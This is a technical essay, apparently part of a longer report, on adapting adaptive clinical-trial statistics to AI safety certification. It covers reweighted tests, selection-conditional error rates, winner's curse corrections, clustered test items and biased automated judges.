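Robertson and Wason developed the method for trials that compare several treatments with a control group, just as a developer might compare several candidates with a deployed model. The statistic is now a weighted sum of the treated patients' results minus a weighted sum of the control patients' results. The average result without treatment is unknown, so the weights must also make it cancel out.

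Let $m$ be the number of patients still to come on the treatment according to the current plan, and $\tilde m$ the number after one allocation has changed. Let $n_0$ be the number of control patients. Each treated patient's result is divided by $w$ and each control patient's by $w_0$, so a smaller divisor means that a result counts for more. The new divisors have to satisfy two equations, which the derivation in Robertson and Wason's preprint solves at every step:

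$$\frac{\tilde m}{\tilde w} - \frac{n_0}{\tilde w_0} = \frac{m}{w} - \frac{n_0}{w_0}, \qquad \frac{\tilde m}{\tilde w^2} + \frac{n_0}{\tilde w_0^2} = \frac{m}{w^2} + \frac{n_0}{w_0^2}$$

The first equation preserves the mean of the remaining part of the statistic, and the second preserves its variance. The solution becomes the new plan, and the process repeats for the next patient.

The worked example has 10 control patients and 11 others, six of whom are planned to get treatment 1. In the actual trial, only four get it, and the method divides those four patients' results by 6, 6, 4.94 and 4.94. The last of the 11 was supposed to get treatment 1 but gets treatment 2. Because no later patients get treatment 1, the method adjusts for this last change through the control group instead, dividing nine of the control results by 9.74 and the tenth by −5.38.

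The weights on treatment 1 and those on the control group each add up to 0.738, so the unknown average cancels. The variance is 0.267, as planned. But the tenth control patient counts in the wrong direction, so a better result for this untreated patient makes the treatment look better. Similarly, in a comparison with a deployed model, a failure by the deployed model could count against the candidate.

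The control group brings other restrictions. If the allocation changes after every item, the allocation rule must not use the control results. A developer that uses its deployed model as the control, and tested it last month, already knows those results and would have to keep them out of the rule. If the allocation changes only between batches, the rule may use earlier control results, but each batch then needs fresh control items.

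Changing the size of the control group as well can leave the equations without a real solution, in which case the experimenter has to accept the null hypothesis. In Robertson and Wason's simulations, this happened in up to 7% of trials under the extreme rule and fewer than 0.4% under a Bayesian rule.

### How much power the reweighting costs

Robertson and Wason compared their tests with ordinary ones in 100,000 simulated trials per scenario. Each treatment started with five patients, and the rule allocated 50 more. With several treatments, they recommend applying the Holm procedure to the reweighted p-values. For two treatments, this means testing the smaller p-value at 2.5% and, if it is significant, the larger one at 5%.

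The Bayesian rule gave each treatment a larger share of new patients as the current probability that the treatment was good rose. The table shows the scenario in which power fell most under the Bayesian rule, and one scenario under the extreme rule.

| Allocation rule | Test | False declarations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme rule, one of two treatments works | Ordinary | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| | Reweighted | 3.7% | 27.5% |
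| Bayesian rule, one of three treatments works | Ordinary | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| | Reweighted | 4.2% | 88.7% |

The reweighted test kept its type I error rate within the nominal level in both cases. Under the Bayesian rule, its power never fell by more than 1.9 percentage points, and it sometimes rose slightly when the allocation changed only between blocks of 40 patients.

The loss under the extreme rule occurs because most of the planned evidence on treatment 2 is usually not collected. Treatment 1 does not work, so its average seldom looks good, and the rule keeps giving it patients. Treatment 2 works but usually gets only its first five patients. The plan assumed about 25 more, so each of the five counts for only about a thirtieth of the treatment's planned result.

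In further simulations with fixed but unequal shares, the gap between the tests became noticeable when a treatment's chance of getting each patient fell below about 15%. Robertson and Wason cite a recommendation to keep that chance between 20% and 80%. With five candidates, a minimum of 20% would rule out any reallocation, so a developer would have to either set a lower minimum and accept some loss of power, or test fewer candidates.

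The loss is harmless for candidates that the developer dropped because they failed too often, but it matters for a good candidate that gets few items because another is using up the budget.

When only one treatment works, pooling all the treatments in a joint hypothesis also reduces power, because it dilutes that treatment's results. In the Bayesian scenario in the table, pooling lowered the reweighted test's power from 88.7% to 59.9%. For the same reason, a developer should avoid adding up the failures of several candidates when only one of them is likely to be safe.

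### A simpler version for batches

Glimm and Robertson's *Familywise error rate control for block response-adaptive randomization* (2022) removes the negative weights. It leaves the control group out of the updates, matches only the variance, as in the example with weights of 0.82 and 1.41, and subtracts the control group's average from every result at the end. The method works only if the allocation changes between batches, the control allocation is fixed, and every treatment gets at least one patient per batch.

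The change recovers part of the lost power. In a batch version of the extreme rule, with one of two treatments working, the ordinary test had a power of 81.0% but an error rate of 7.2%. The original reweighting had a power of 44.8% and the new one had 57.6%, both with error rates below 5%. Under the Bayesian rule, the three tests had almost the same power.

Glimm and Robertson also warn against computing the statistic after every batch and testing when it looks favourable. The experimenter is free to choose where the items go, but not when to test. To have a chance of stopping early, the experimenter has to divide the 5% error rate among the possible stopping points in advance.

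### What changes when failures are rare

When the developer tests candidates against a fixed limit, there is no control group, so the restrictions on control allocation and the negative weights do not arise. The method also assumes that the experimenter knows the variance of the results. This holds for a borderline candidate, since an item with a 5% failure rate has a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95$. The variance is unknown in a comparison with a deployed model, but estimating it did not push the Holm version's error rate above 5% in Robertson and Wason's simulations.

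The normality assumption does not hold. Robertson and Wason suggest a normal approximation for pass/fail data, but when failures are rare, a developer can exceed the 5% limit without trying to. Suppose the plan is 40 items, then 60. After the first 40, the developer instead orders the smallest second batch that could earn a certificate. That batch is 17 items if there were no failures and 45 if there was one. If every item in the second batch passes, the total reaches 3.597 in the first case and 3.598 in the second. After two or more failures, the developer gives up. A borderline candidate is certified after no failures in the first batch 5.4% of the time and after one failure 2.7% of the time, so the false certification rate is 8.1%.

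Newer large-sample methods have the same difficulty. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (Niu and Ren, 2026) shows that the usual test statistics can be non-normal even in very large samples, and it simulates the correct cutoffs. But its guarantee also holds only as the sample grows, and a developer whose verdict depends on one or two failures is far from that limit.

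The developer could instead compute an exact p-value for each batch and combine them with the inverse normal rule. This keeps the error rate below 5%, but the number of items needed rises steeply with the number of batches. With equal weights and no failures, certification takes 59 items in one batch, 82 split across two, 145 across five and 240 across ten. A small batch can lower the combined score even when it is clean. A clean batch of 13 items does so because its p-value is 51%. A single clean item has a p-value of 95%, so this approach can never certify a model if the allocation changes after every item.

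Müller and Schäfer's method from the two-stage case works better here, because the developer can apply it again at every change, using exact probabilities.

In the earlier example, a developer with a 93-item plan could switch after 40 clean items to a test of 28 more clean items. After 14 of those are clean, a borderline candidate has a 48.8% chance of passing. If the developer then wants to allow for a failure, it can switch to a test of 34 more items with one failure allowed, which a borderline candidate also passes 48.8% of the time. It can repeat this after every item without raising the error rate above that of the original plan. With several candidates, it can do the same for each joint hypothesis.

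All of these calculations assume that earlier results do not predict the outcomes of new items. Bandit rankings often violate this assumption. In Zouhar and colleagues' set-up, all the models work through the same list, but some are further along than others. If B has already failed items 60 to 65, the developer knows that A is approaching a difficult stretch and could stop A just before it. To prevent this, the developer can draw fresh items for each candidate after the shared first stage.

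### Exact tests that count the possible paths

If the developer can write down its whole allocation rule in advance, it can calculate the probability of every possible outcome. The probability of a record with $x$ failures in $n$ items is

$$g \, p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

where $p$ is the candidate's failure rate. For a test of fixed length, $g$ is the number of ways to arrange the failures. For an adaptive test, it counts only the sequences that the rule allows, each weighted by the probability of the allocation decisions along the way.

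For the developer that ran 34 more items after exactly one failure in 59, $g$ is 59 for a single failure in all 93 items. The failure must have occurred in the first 59, because otherwise the developer would have stopped there. An ordinary test counts 93 possible positions for it. The calculation that gave this procedure an error rate of 7.5% also used 59.

Once the developer knows the true error rate, it can tighten the rule. It could certify the candidate after 68 items with no failures or, if exactly one of the 68 fails, continue to 102 items and certify it only if no more fail. This rule has an error rate of 4.97%. It still gives the developer a second chance but requires nine more items at each decision point.

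With two candidates and hundreds of items, there are so many possible sequences that a computer has to group them. *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials* (Baas, Jacko and Villar, 2025) provides an algorithm that can handle up to 1,000 participants, compared with an earlier limit of around 100.

Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025), in *A computational method for type I error rate control*, study trials that compare two treatments with success-or-failure outcomes. They examined a rule meant to maximise power by giving more patients to the treatment with more variable results. With the ordinary test, the type I error rate rose to about 15% when success rates were close to 0 or 1, in trials of both 50 and 250 patients. They cite an error rate of 82.2% for one such rule in a trial of 50. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) reports that several earlier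 fixes do not control this inflation satisfactorily.

Safety tests fall in this range because good candidates seldom fail. The rule is unstable there, since small differences in the estimated rates change the allocation a lot. Estimated success rates of 50% and 52% give an almost equal split, while 97% and 99% give a split of 63% to 37%.

The exact tests restore the 5% limit, but adaptive allocation may no longer be worthwhile with them. Baas and colleagues compared the best exact test under this rule with the best one under an equal split. The adaptive design gained at most about two percentage points of power. It lost about 20 points with 50 patients and success rates of 1% and 20%, and about 10 points with 250 patients and rates of 1% and 5%. They got better results by using a computer to search for an allocation rule that already keeps the ordinary test's error rate low, and then applying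 an exact test.

These published tests test the hypothesis that two treatments have the same success rate. A test against a fixed limit can use the same counting, but the number of items that A receives may depend on B's results, and therefore on B's unknown failure rate. The developer would have to check the error rate for every possible value of B's rate or, with five candidates, for every combination of the other four rates. The developer also has to follow the written rule to the end. A developer that wants to read the transcripts and use its judgement cannot list the sequences in advance, so it needs the chain of exact changes or a combination test with a few large batches.

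## The error rate for the model that was selected

Closed testing limits the rate of false certification to 5% across all repetitions of a procedure. This limit applies to the average over repetitions in which the developer selects candidate A, B or C, but the public sees only the model that comes out of one repetition. A customer who hears that the developer selected B might want to know how often the procedure certifies an unsafe B after selecting it, which the familywise error rate does not measure.

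Gao, Ye and Zhao (2026), in *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials*, define a rate that does. Let $S$ be the set of candidates that the developer takes into the final stage. The *selection-conditional error rate* for a particular set $s$ is the probability of at least one false certification among the repetitions in which $S = s$. The law of total probability connects it to the familywise rate:

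$$\text{FWER} = \sum_s P(S=s)\,\text{FWER}(s) \;\le\; \max_s \text{FWER}(s)$$

The weights $P(S=s)$ add up to 1, so if every selection-conditional rate is at most 5%, the familywise rate, which is their weighted average, is too. The reverse isn't true, because the average can be below 5% even when one of the conditional rates is much higher. In Gao and colleagues' example, the error rate is 4% for selections that happen 99% of the time and 50% for selections that happen 1% of the time. The average is 4.46%, although the test passes half of the unsafe models chosen in the rare selections.

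Neither rate is the probability that a certified model is unsafe. The selection-conditional rate also differs from the conditional error function, which only has to average 5% over all first-stage results.

### A trial with five treatments

Gao and colleagues simulated a trial of five treatments and a control, with 100 patients in each group. Treatment 1 worked, treatments 2 to 4 had no effect, and treatment 5 was slightly harmful. After the first stage, only the treatment with the best average continued, with 100 new patients and 100 new controls. Gao and colleagues applied three tests at the 5% level: a closed combination test, a selective test that corrects for choosing the best treatment, and an ordinary test of the second-stage data alone. The combination test used Dunnett's test for the joint hypotheses and combined the stages with the equal-weight inverse normal rule.

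| | Closed combination test | Selective test | Second stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals when a useless treatment was selected | 9.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| False approvals when the harmful treatment was selected | 7.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Familywise error rate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Approvals when the effective treatment was selected (power) | 68% | 71% | 55% |

The combination test's familywise error rate is far below 5% because the effective treatment won the first stage 89% of the time. A useless treatment needed exceptionally lucky first-stage results to beat it, and the combination test counted those results again in the final analysis. If none of the five treatments worked, each would be equally likely to win, and by symmetry the conditional error rate would equal the familywise rate of 5%. The conditional rate is inflated when an unsafe candidate has beaten a good one.

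The selective test had more power than the combination test and also gave the stronger guarantee. When the two best treatments continued instead of one, the difference in power grew, with 66% for the selective test and 58% for the combination test. The combination test's conditional error rate in that case was 6.8% if both treatments were useless. Gao and colleagues attribute the selective test's advantage to its use of the exact selection rule, whereas a combination test allows for many other rules. They do not claim that the advantage holds in general.

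The 9.4% does not apply to every design. In the running example with three candidates, 40 first-stage items and the product rule, the second-stage level for the joint hypothesis ABC is never more than 2.3%, so the conditional error cannot exceed 2.3% whichever model is selected. But with levels from the planned 119-item test, A needed only 44 more clean items after a clean first stage. A borderline A with a clean first stage would pass those 44 items 10.5% of the time.

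### How the selective test works

Suppose the developer's rule is to continue with the candidate that has the fewest failures in 40 items, with ties going to the earlier letter. A has none, B has one and C has four. Given B's and C's results, the rule would have selected A with either zero failures or one, which a borderline A achieves 39.9% of the time. The selective test compares A's record only with records that would also have led to its selection. If A must finish with no failures in all its items, the number $n$ of second-stage items has to satisfy

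$$\frac{0.95^{40+n}}{0.399} \le 0.05$$

This requires 37 more clean items, compared with 74 under the closed product test and 59 if the developer ignores the first stage. If B had also had a clean record, A could have been selected only if its record was clean too. Those 40 items would then not count, and A would need the full 59.

The calculation assumes that B's results carry no information about A's. This assumption fails when related candidates are tested on the same items, whereas the Bonferroni version of the closed test remains valid under any correlation between their results. The developer also has to choose $n$ without using A's first-stage results.

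For normally distributed data, Gao and colleagues pool the two stages into one z-score, $W$. They hold fixed the parts of the first-stage results that are independent of $W$, and find the lowest value, $L$, at which the treatment would still have won. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1-\Phi(W)}{1-\Phi(L)}$$

A pooled score of 3 would normally give a p-value of 0.13%. If the winner's first-stage z-score was 1 point above the runner-up's, the selective p-value is 0.3%. If the lead was only 0.1, $L$ is 2.72 and the selective p-value is 41%. A near tie between two excellent candidates can therefore prevent either from being certified, which is a serious drawback for a developer whose checkpoints are similar.

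### A rule that can be run again

The number 37 depends on whether the developer would still have selected A if A had failed once. If ties had gone to B, the developer would not have selected A in that case, and A would need 59 items. A selective test therefore requires a selection rule that the analyst can apply to data that were not observed.

A release committee may not have a rule for selecting a model. It might read the transcripts, weigh running costs, listen to an engineer who distrusts candidate B, and choose A. Gao and colleagues point out that writing down the reasons for the actual decision is not enough, because those reasons do not determine what the committee would have decided on other data.

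The method in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Freidling, Zhao and Gao, 2024) illustrates the requirement. Their main example is a trial that may continue only with patients at high genetic risk if those patients respond better at first. The analyst generates alternative random assignments of patients to drug and placebo, re-runs the selection rule on each, and discards those that would have led to a different choice. The p-value is the share of the remaining assignments, weighted by their probabilities, that make the drug look at least as good as the actual assignment did. This method needs no model of the patients' outcomes, and might suit uplift studies that assign participants at random. But a defined statistic has to capture everything about the earlier assignments that influenced the next stage. Freidling and colleagues suggest telling the people who recruit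 for the next stage nothing about those assignments beyond that statistic.

If the committee wants to stay free to choose what to test, its only option is to use the last batch alone. Chen and Andrews (2023), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, prove that no conditionally valid method can improve on this when nothing restricts how the experimenter chooses what to test. The method works even if nobody fully understands how the people involved make decisions, provided that they choose the candidate and decide when testing will end before the last batch begins.

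Chen and Andrews can use more information from the earlier batches if every decision depends only on differences between the candidates. Their large-sample method then adds one summary of the earlier results to the last batch. A safety developer would often not meet this condition, because it would presumably abandon all its candidates if they all failed too often, and that decision depends on absolute failure rates.

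### Which rate should a release certificate state?

The familywise rate includes the protection provided by the first stage, so a procedure that seldom selects an unsafe model has a low error rate even if its final test is lenient. The selection-conditional rate measures how often the final test passes an unsafe model that the first stage has already selected.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue for the conditional rate with a simulation in which one candidate is truly better than the rest. Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence intervals for the winner contained its true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won. An analyst who picks the wrong winner is then "wrong twice", about which candidate is best and about how good the chosen one is. For a developer, the certificate would be least reliable when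 the developer had chosen the wrong checkpoint. Chen and Andrews add that a reader who learns how the experiment unfolded could reasonably disbelieve a rate that holds only on average, but they don't say which rate is correct in general.

The argument against requiring conditional control is that it can reduce power. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, observe that every procedure with conditional control also has unconditional control. A developer that requires only unconditional control can therefore choose from a larger set of procedures, the best of which is at least as powerful as the best conditional one. One conditional test they examine divides the smallest p-value by the second smallest and rejects if the ratio is at most 5%. With p-values of 0.001 and 0.002, it certifies neither candidate, while a Bonferroni correction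 for two candidates certifies both. In their simulations with 100 hypotheses, this test lost power as the number of real effects grew, while an unconditional test of the selected hypothesis gained power.

The familywise error rate is a weaker criterion than the error rate for the selected model, although Freidling and colleagues call it "unnecessarily strict" when only one hypothesis is of interest. The strictness comes from methods such as closed testing, which control the familywise rate by adjusting for candidates that the developer has already dropped.

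A regulator that oversees many releases might prefer the familywise rate, because it limits how many developers issue at least one false certificate. In the five-treatment simulation, only about 1.6% of the combination test's approvals went to treatments that did not work, because the 9.4% applied to a selection that rarely happened. Medical regulators have so far described error control for the trial as a whole. According to Gao and colleagues, neither the US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance nor an international draft from 2025 discusses the selection-conditional rate. They favour using this rate for the final decision, but present this as their own position and ask for wider debate.

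For a certificate that names one model, controlling the conditional error rate seems better. In the running example, this takes only 59 new clean items for A, while the closed product test needs 74. The choice is harder when the second stage is an uplift trial with only a few experts. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that conditional control can remove almost all power, and that controlling the familywise rate, a weaker goal, may then be more realistic. A developer that settles for the familywise rate should say that this rate is an average over the models the developer might have selected.

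### How much better the winner looks than it is

Selection also makes the estimate of the chosen model's failure rate too low. If five independent candidates all have a true failure rate of 5%, the one with the fewest failures in 40 test items has an observed failure rate of 1.5% on average. Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much selecting the top model overstates its score on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then rescaled this difference to the full number of tasks to estimate the bias. On SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 models on 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That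 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

When Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. But the same correction applies to whichever model holds a given leaderboard position. It corrects for average bias but does not limit the error for the particular model that won.

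*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does target the particular winner, and it reduces the near-tie problem by adding some randomness to the selection. Each candidate's probability of selection rises exponentially with its score, and the analyst sets how much selection quality to give up. With five candidates and an allowed average loss of 0.1 standard deviations of the scores, a candidate that leads another by half a standard deviation is about 3,000 times as likely to be selected. With a lead of 0.05, it is only about twice as likely. The randomness therefore matters mainly when candidates are almost equal, and the analyst knows exactly how it influences the selection. In one comparison, an older conditional method that always selects the top scorer gave intervals almost six times as long as the new method's. A committee that wants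 to make the final decision itself would find this rule no easier to accept than a fixed one.

### When selection makes a later audit stricter

A developer often selects a checkpoint, trains an update to it, and then tests whether the update is an improvement. The usual advice is to compare the two on new items, because the checkpoint was selected partly by luck on the old ones. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that this luck can help the developer. It inflates the checkpoint's score on the old items, so an update has to do better to look like an improvement. Reusing the old items also saves money, since the developer already has the checkpoint's answers and needs to run only the update.

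Their audit counts *repairs* (items that the checkpoint failed and the update passes) and *regressions* (items that the checkpoint passed and the update fails). With $b$ repairs and $c$ regressions, the p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. Twelve repairs and four regressions give a p-value of 3.8%. Chen and Li prove that, conditional on which checkpoint won, the probability of accepting an update that is no better than the checkpoint is at most 5%. This holds because changing a regression into a repair changes one of the checkpoint's passes into a failure, which makes that checkpoint less likely to have won. Selection therefore makes repairs rarer.

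The proof allows any correlation between candidates on the same item, but it requires independent items and selection of the top scorer with a fixed rule for ties. The developer must also fix the recipe for each candidate's update before seeing the selection results. Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails because the developer used those results to choose the update. The 5% guarantee covers only a single update, so errors can accumulate over repeated updates.

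In a test on classifying banking queries, the audit with reused items accepted 22 of 24 updates trained to help and none of 24 trained in ways meant to cause harm. An audit with the same budget but only new items accepted 21 of the updates trained to help and none of the others. On a word-inflection task, the audit with reused items accepted 26 of 32 helpful updates, and the audit with only new items accepted 28. Neither study established that reuse leads to more accurate deployed models. Reuse did better in older experiments, where it accepted 99 of 112 beneficial updates and the audit with only new items accepted 86.

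This audit has little power when failures are rare. It needs at least five repairs to reach the 5% level, even with no regressions, and a checkpoint that passed all 40 of its items has no failures to repair. The protection also applies only to the claim that the update is better than its predecessor. For a fixed limit such as 5%, reusing items can make the update look safer than it is, because it may inherit some of the checkpoint's luck on those items. In one group of Chen and Li's experiments, updated models scored 1.5 points higher on the reused items than on new ones.

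## Dependence between items and judges within a stage

Closed tests, selective tests and tests of a single candidate all start from stagewise p-values. The exact binomial formula gives a valid p-value only if the items' outcomes are independent and every score is correct. If either assumption fails, the p-value is invalid, and no formula for combining p-values across stages can correct it.

Items can depend on one another in several ways. A test writer may produce ten paraphrases from one template, or the developer may run the same prompt several times. Red-teamers who find a weakness often write many attacks that exploit it. One automated judge may also score every response, so a quirk of the judge affects all the scores. A Bonferroni correction remains valid when several candidates fail on the same items, but it does not account for clustering among one candidate's failures.

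### The design effect

Suppose a candidate passes 300 items, ten from each of 30 templates, and the safety threshold is 1%. If the items are independent, the p-value is $0.99^{300} = 0.049$, and the developer certifies the candidate.

Now suppose the outcomes of any two items from the same template have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3. If a borderline candidate fails one item from a template, it fails each of the others with probability 30.7% instead of 1%. The same number of failures is concentrated in fewer templates, so a clean record is more likely.

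Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*. If each cluster has $m$ items, the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than it would be for independent items by the factor

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

because each item is correlated with $m-1$ others. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the *effective sample size*. Here the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 items carry roughly the information of 81, and the p-value is about $0.99^{81} = 0.44$. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 0.20.

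Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the p-value of a clean record is the probability that every template comes out clean. That probability depends on how the failure rate varies between templates. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's failure rate from a beta distribution. For the same 300 items and correlation, this model gives a p-value of 0.27.

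Other distributions with the same average and correlation give p-values between 0.11 and 0.38, if items are independent once the template's failure rate is known. The p-value is lowest if 0.3% of templates always fail and the rest fail 0.7% of the time. It is highest if about 3% of templates fail 31% of the time and the rest never fail. The figure of 0.44 is therefore somewhat too pessimistic, but none of these values would justify a certificate.

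A test record with no failures also gives no information about $\rho$, because estimates of the correlation depend on how failures cluster. The developer has to estimate it from other data, such as the results of a weaker checkpoint tested on the same templates.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average cluster size as an approximation when clusters differ in size. This can be inaccurate when the sizes differ a lot. Fifteen templates with one item each and fifteen with 19 each also average ten items, but their design effect is 6.1, which leaves an effective sample of only 49.

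In the running example, clustering can push the combination test's false certification rate above the stated limit. Suppose the 40 first-stage items come from four templates of ten items each and the 60 second-stage items from six new templates. Under the product rule, the developer certifies a candidate that passes all 100 items. A borderline candidate would pass them all 0.6% of the time if the items were independent. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3, it passes them all 11.2% of the time, more than twice the limit.

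### How strongly test items cluster

Dependence is clearest in repeated runs of one prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent would make the interval for its performance on new problems about half as wide as it should be.

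As the number of runs grows, the effective sample size for one prompt approaches $1/\rho$. With $\rho$ at 0.74, unlimited runs of one prompt give only as much information as single runs of 1.34 prompts. Zhou and colleagues measured this correlation on one benchmark at one temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is), and a higher temperature would probably lower it.

Refusals of harmful requests show a similar pattern. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each with different temperatures and random seeds. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same kind of response all 20 times for 68% of the prompts. Larsen emphasises that a single run can be misleading for the other 32%, but the consistency of most prompts also means that 20 runs of one prompt are far from equivalent to runs of 20 different prompts.

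The correlation varies widely between tasks. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, the correlation within scenarios ranged from nearly zero to 0.31. None of these studies measured paraphrased safety prompts, so the 0.3 in the worked example is plausible but not established.

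*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) measured clustering among attack prompts with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. The statistic was between 0.61 and 0.66 for the three parts of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and between 0.73 and 0.88 for four sets of attacks from the vulnerability scanner Garak.

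These scores measure how similar the prompts' texts are, and similar prompts do not necessarily fail together. But Llewellyn and colleagues also ran four Garak tests on two small models and inferred the number of clusters from both the texts and the results. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, a range that includes the 3.7 in the worked example.

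Published results often omit the information needed to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of these were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is what users receive. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found none that reported how the results depended on one another.

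### Repairs for clustered items

The simplest fix is to draw one item from each template. If the templates are independent draws from the source the claim covers, the items are too, and the exact binomial test applies.

The developer can also make the template the unit of analysis by running all ten items and counting the template as failed if any item fails. This is valid whatever the correlation within templates, because a template fails at least as often as its average item. But it rejects good candidates much more often. A candidate with an independent 0.1% chance of failing each item passes 299 single items 74% of the time, but passes 299 templates of ten only 5% of the time. The extra items are worth running only if the developer wants to make a claim about whole templates.

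The table compares these methods with the two corrections that assume a correlation of 0.3. The threshold is 1%, and every item passes.

| Method | P-value for 30 clean templates | Clean templates needed | Total items needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all items as independent | 0.049 | 30 | 300 | None if items are clustered |
| Effective sample size | 0.44 | 111 | 1,110 | Approximate |
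| Beta-binomial model | 0.27 | 70 | 700 | Exact only if the model and correlation are right |
| One item per template | 0.74 | 299 | 299 | Exact for independent templates |
| Template as the unit | 0.74 | 299 | 2,990 | Exact for independent templates |

Drawing one item per template takes the fewest items of any valid method here, but it needs 299 different templates. The beta-binomial model needs only 70, which helps if templates are hard to write, but that number assumes a correlation of 0.3. If the true correlation is 0.6, a borderline candidate passes all 70 templates 18% of the time.

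*Cluster-robust* standard errors do not require assuming a correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies them to model evaluations by adding a term for how items in the same cluster deviate together from the average score. When no item fails, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is also zero, as if the failure rate were known exactly. Cluster-robust standard errors are also unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), citing work by Cameron and Miller, gives a minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters have error rates of 8% to 12%.

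*Hierarchical models* estimate a separate failure rate for each cluster and share information between clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues' model predicted held-out results better than models that ignored the clusters. But it initially treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a poor assumption when failures are rare. After ten clean items, it still estimates a template's failure rate at 8.3%, so 30 clean templates would leave the estimate far above a 1% threshold. A developer could assume in advance that failures are rare, but the certificate would then depend partly on that assumption. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers related models for small evaluation budgets, but their confidence intervals are valid only in large samples.

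When a candidate and a deployed model answer the same prompts, much of a hard prompt's effect cancels out of the difference between their results, so the comparison needs a different correction. *Who Gets Named* warns that the ordinary design effect would correct such comparisons in the wrong direction. If the developer estimates the uncertainty by resampling, they should keep all the models' responses to a prompt together, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains.

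### Random error and steady bias in judges

An automated judge may by chance miss more failures than usual in one sample, but such random errors average out over many independent items. If the judge consistently misses a certain kind of failure, its failure count stays biased however many items the developer runs.

Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. For a candidate with a true failure rate $p$, the judged failure rate approaches

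$$p_J = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

The raw judge output estimates $p_J$, which in general equals $p$ only if the judge is perfect (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

Suppose the judge misses 40% of failures and raises no false alarms. A borderline candidate with a true failure rate of 5% then has a judged rate of 3%. It has a 17% chance of passing a test of 59 items with no failures allowed. Its chance of passing rises to about 60% on a larger test, with about 360 items and up to 11 failures allowed, because the extra items make the estimate of the judged rate more precise but don't correct for the failures the judge misses.

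The bias can also make a certificate safer. *SARSteer* (2025) had human annotators check 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had missed three of 186 unsafe responses but had flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. With this judge, a perfectly safe candidate would have a judged failure rate of about 14%. The developer would rarely certify an unsafe model, but it also could not certify a safe one at a 5% threshold.

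Judges perform worse on responses to attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human annotators agreed with an automated judge on only 1,437 of 6,642 responses it had flagged as harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. Because the annotators saw only flagged responses, the study does not measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed, and those are the errors that lead to false certificates.

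The paper also cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If one candidate tends to apologise before giving harmful help, a judge might miss most of its failures. A developer that moves items to the candidate with the fewest judged failures would then favour this candidate. New second-stage items correct for a first stage that went well by chance, but not for the judge's bias if the same judge scores them.

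### More judges and more votes

Asking the same judge again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had each of seven models check every answer to a set of reasoning questions ten times. On the set where half the answers were correct, a model's ten verdicts on an answer carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

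A panel of different judges does somewhat better, but far less well than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Applying the design effect to the judges gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

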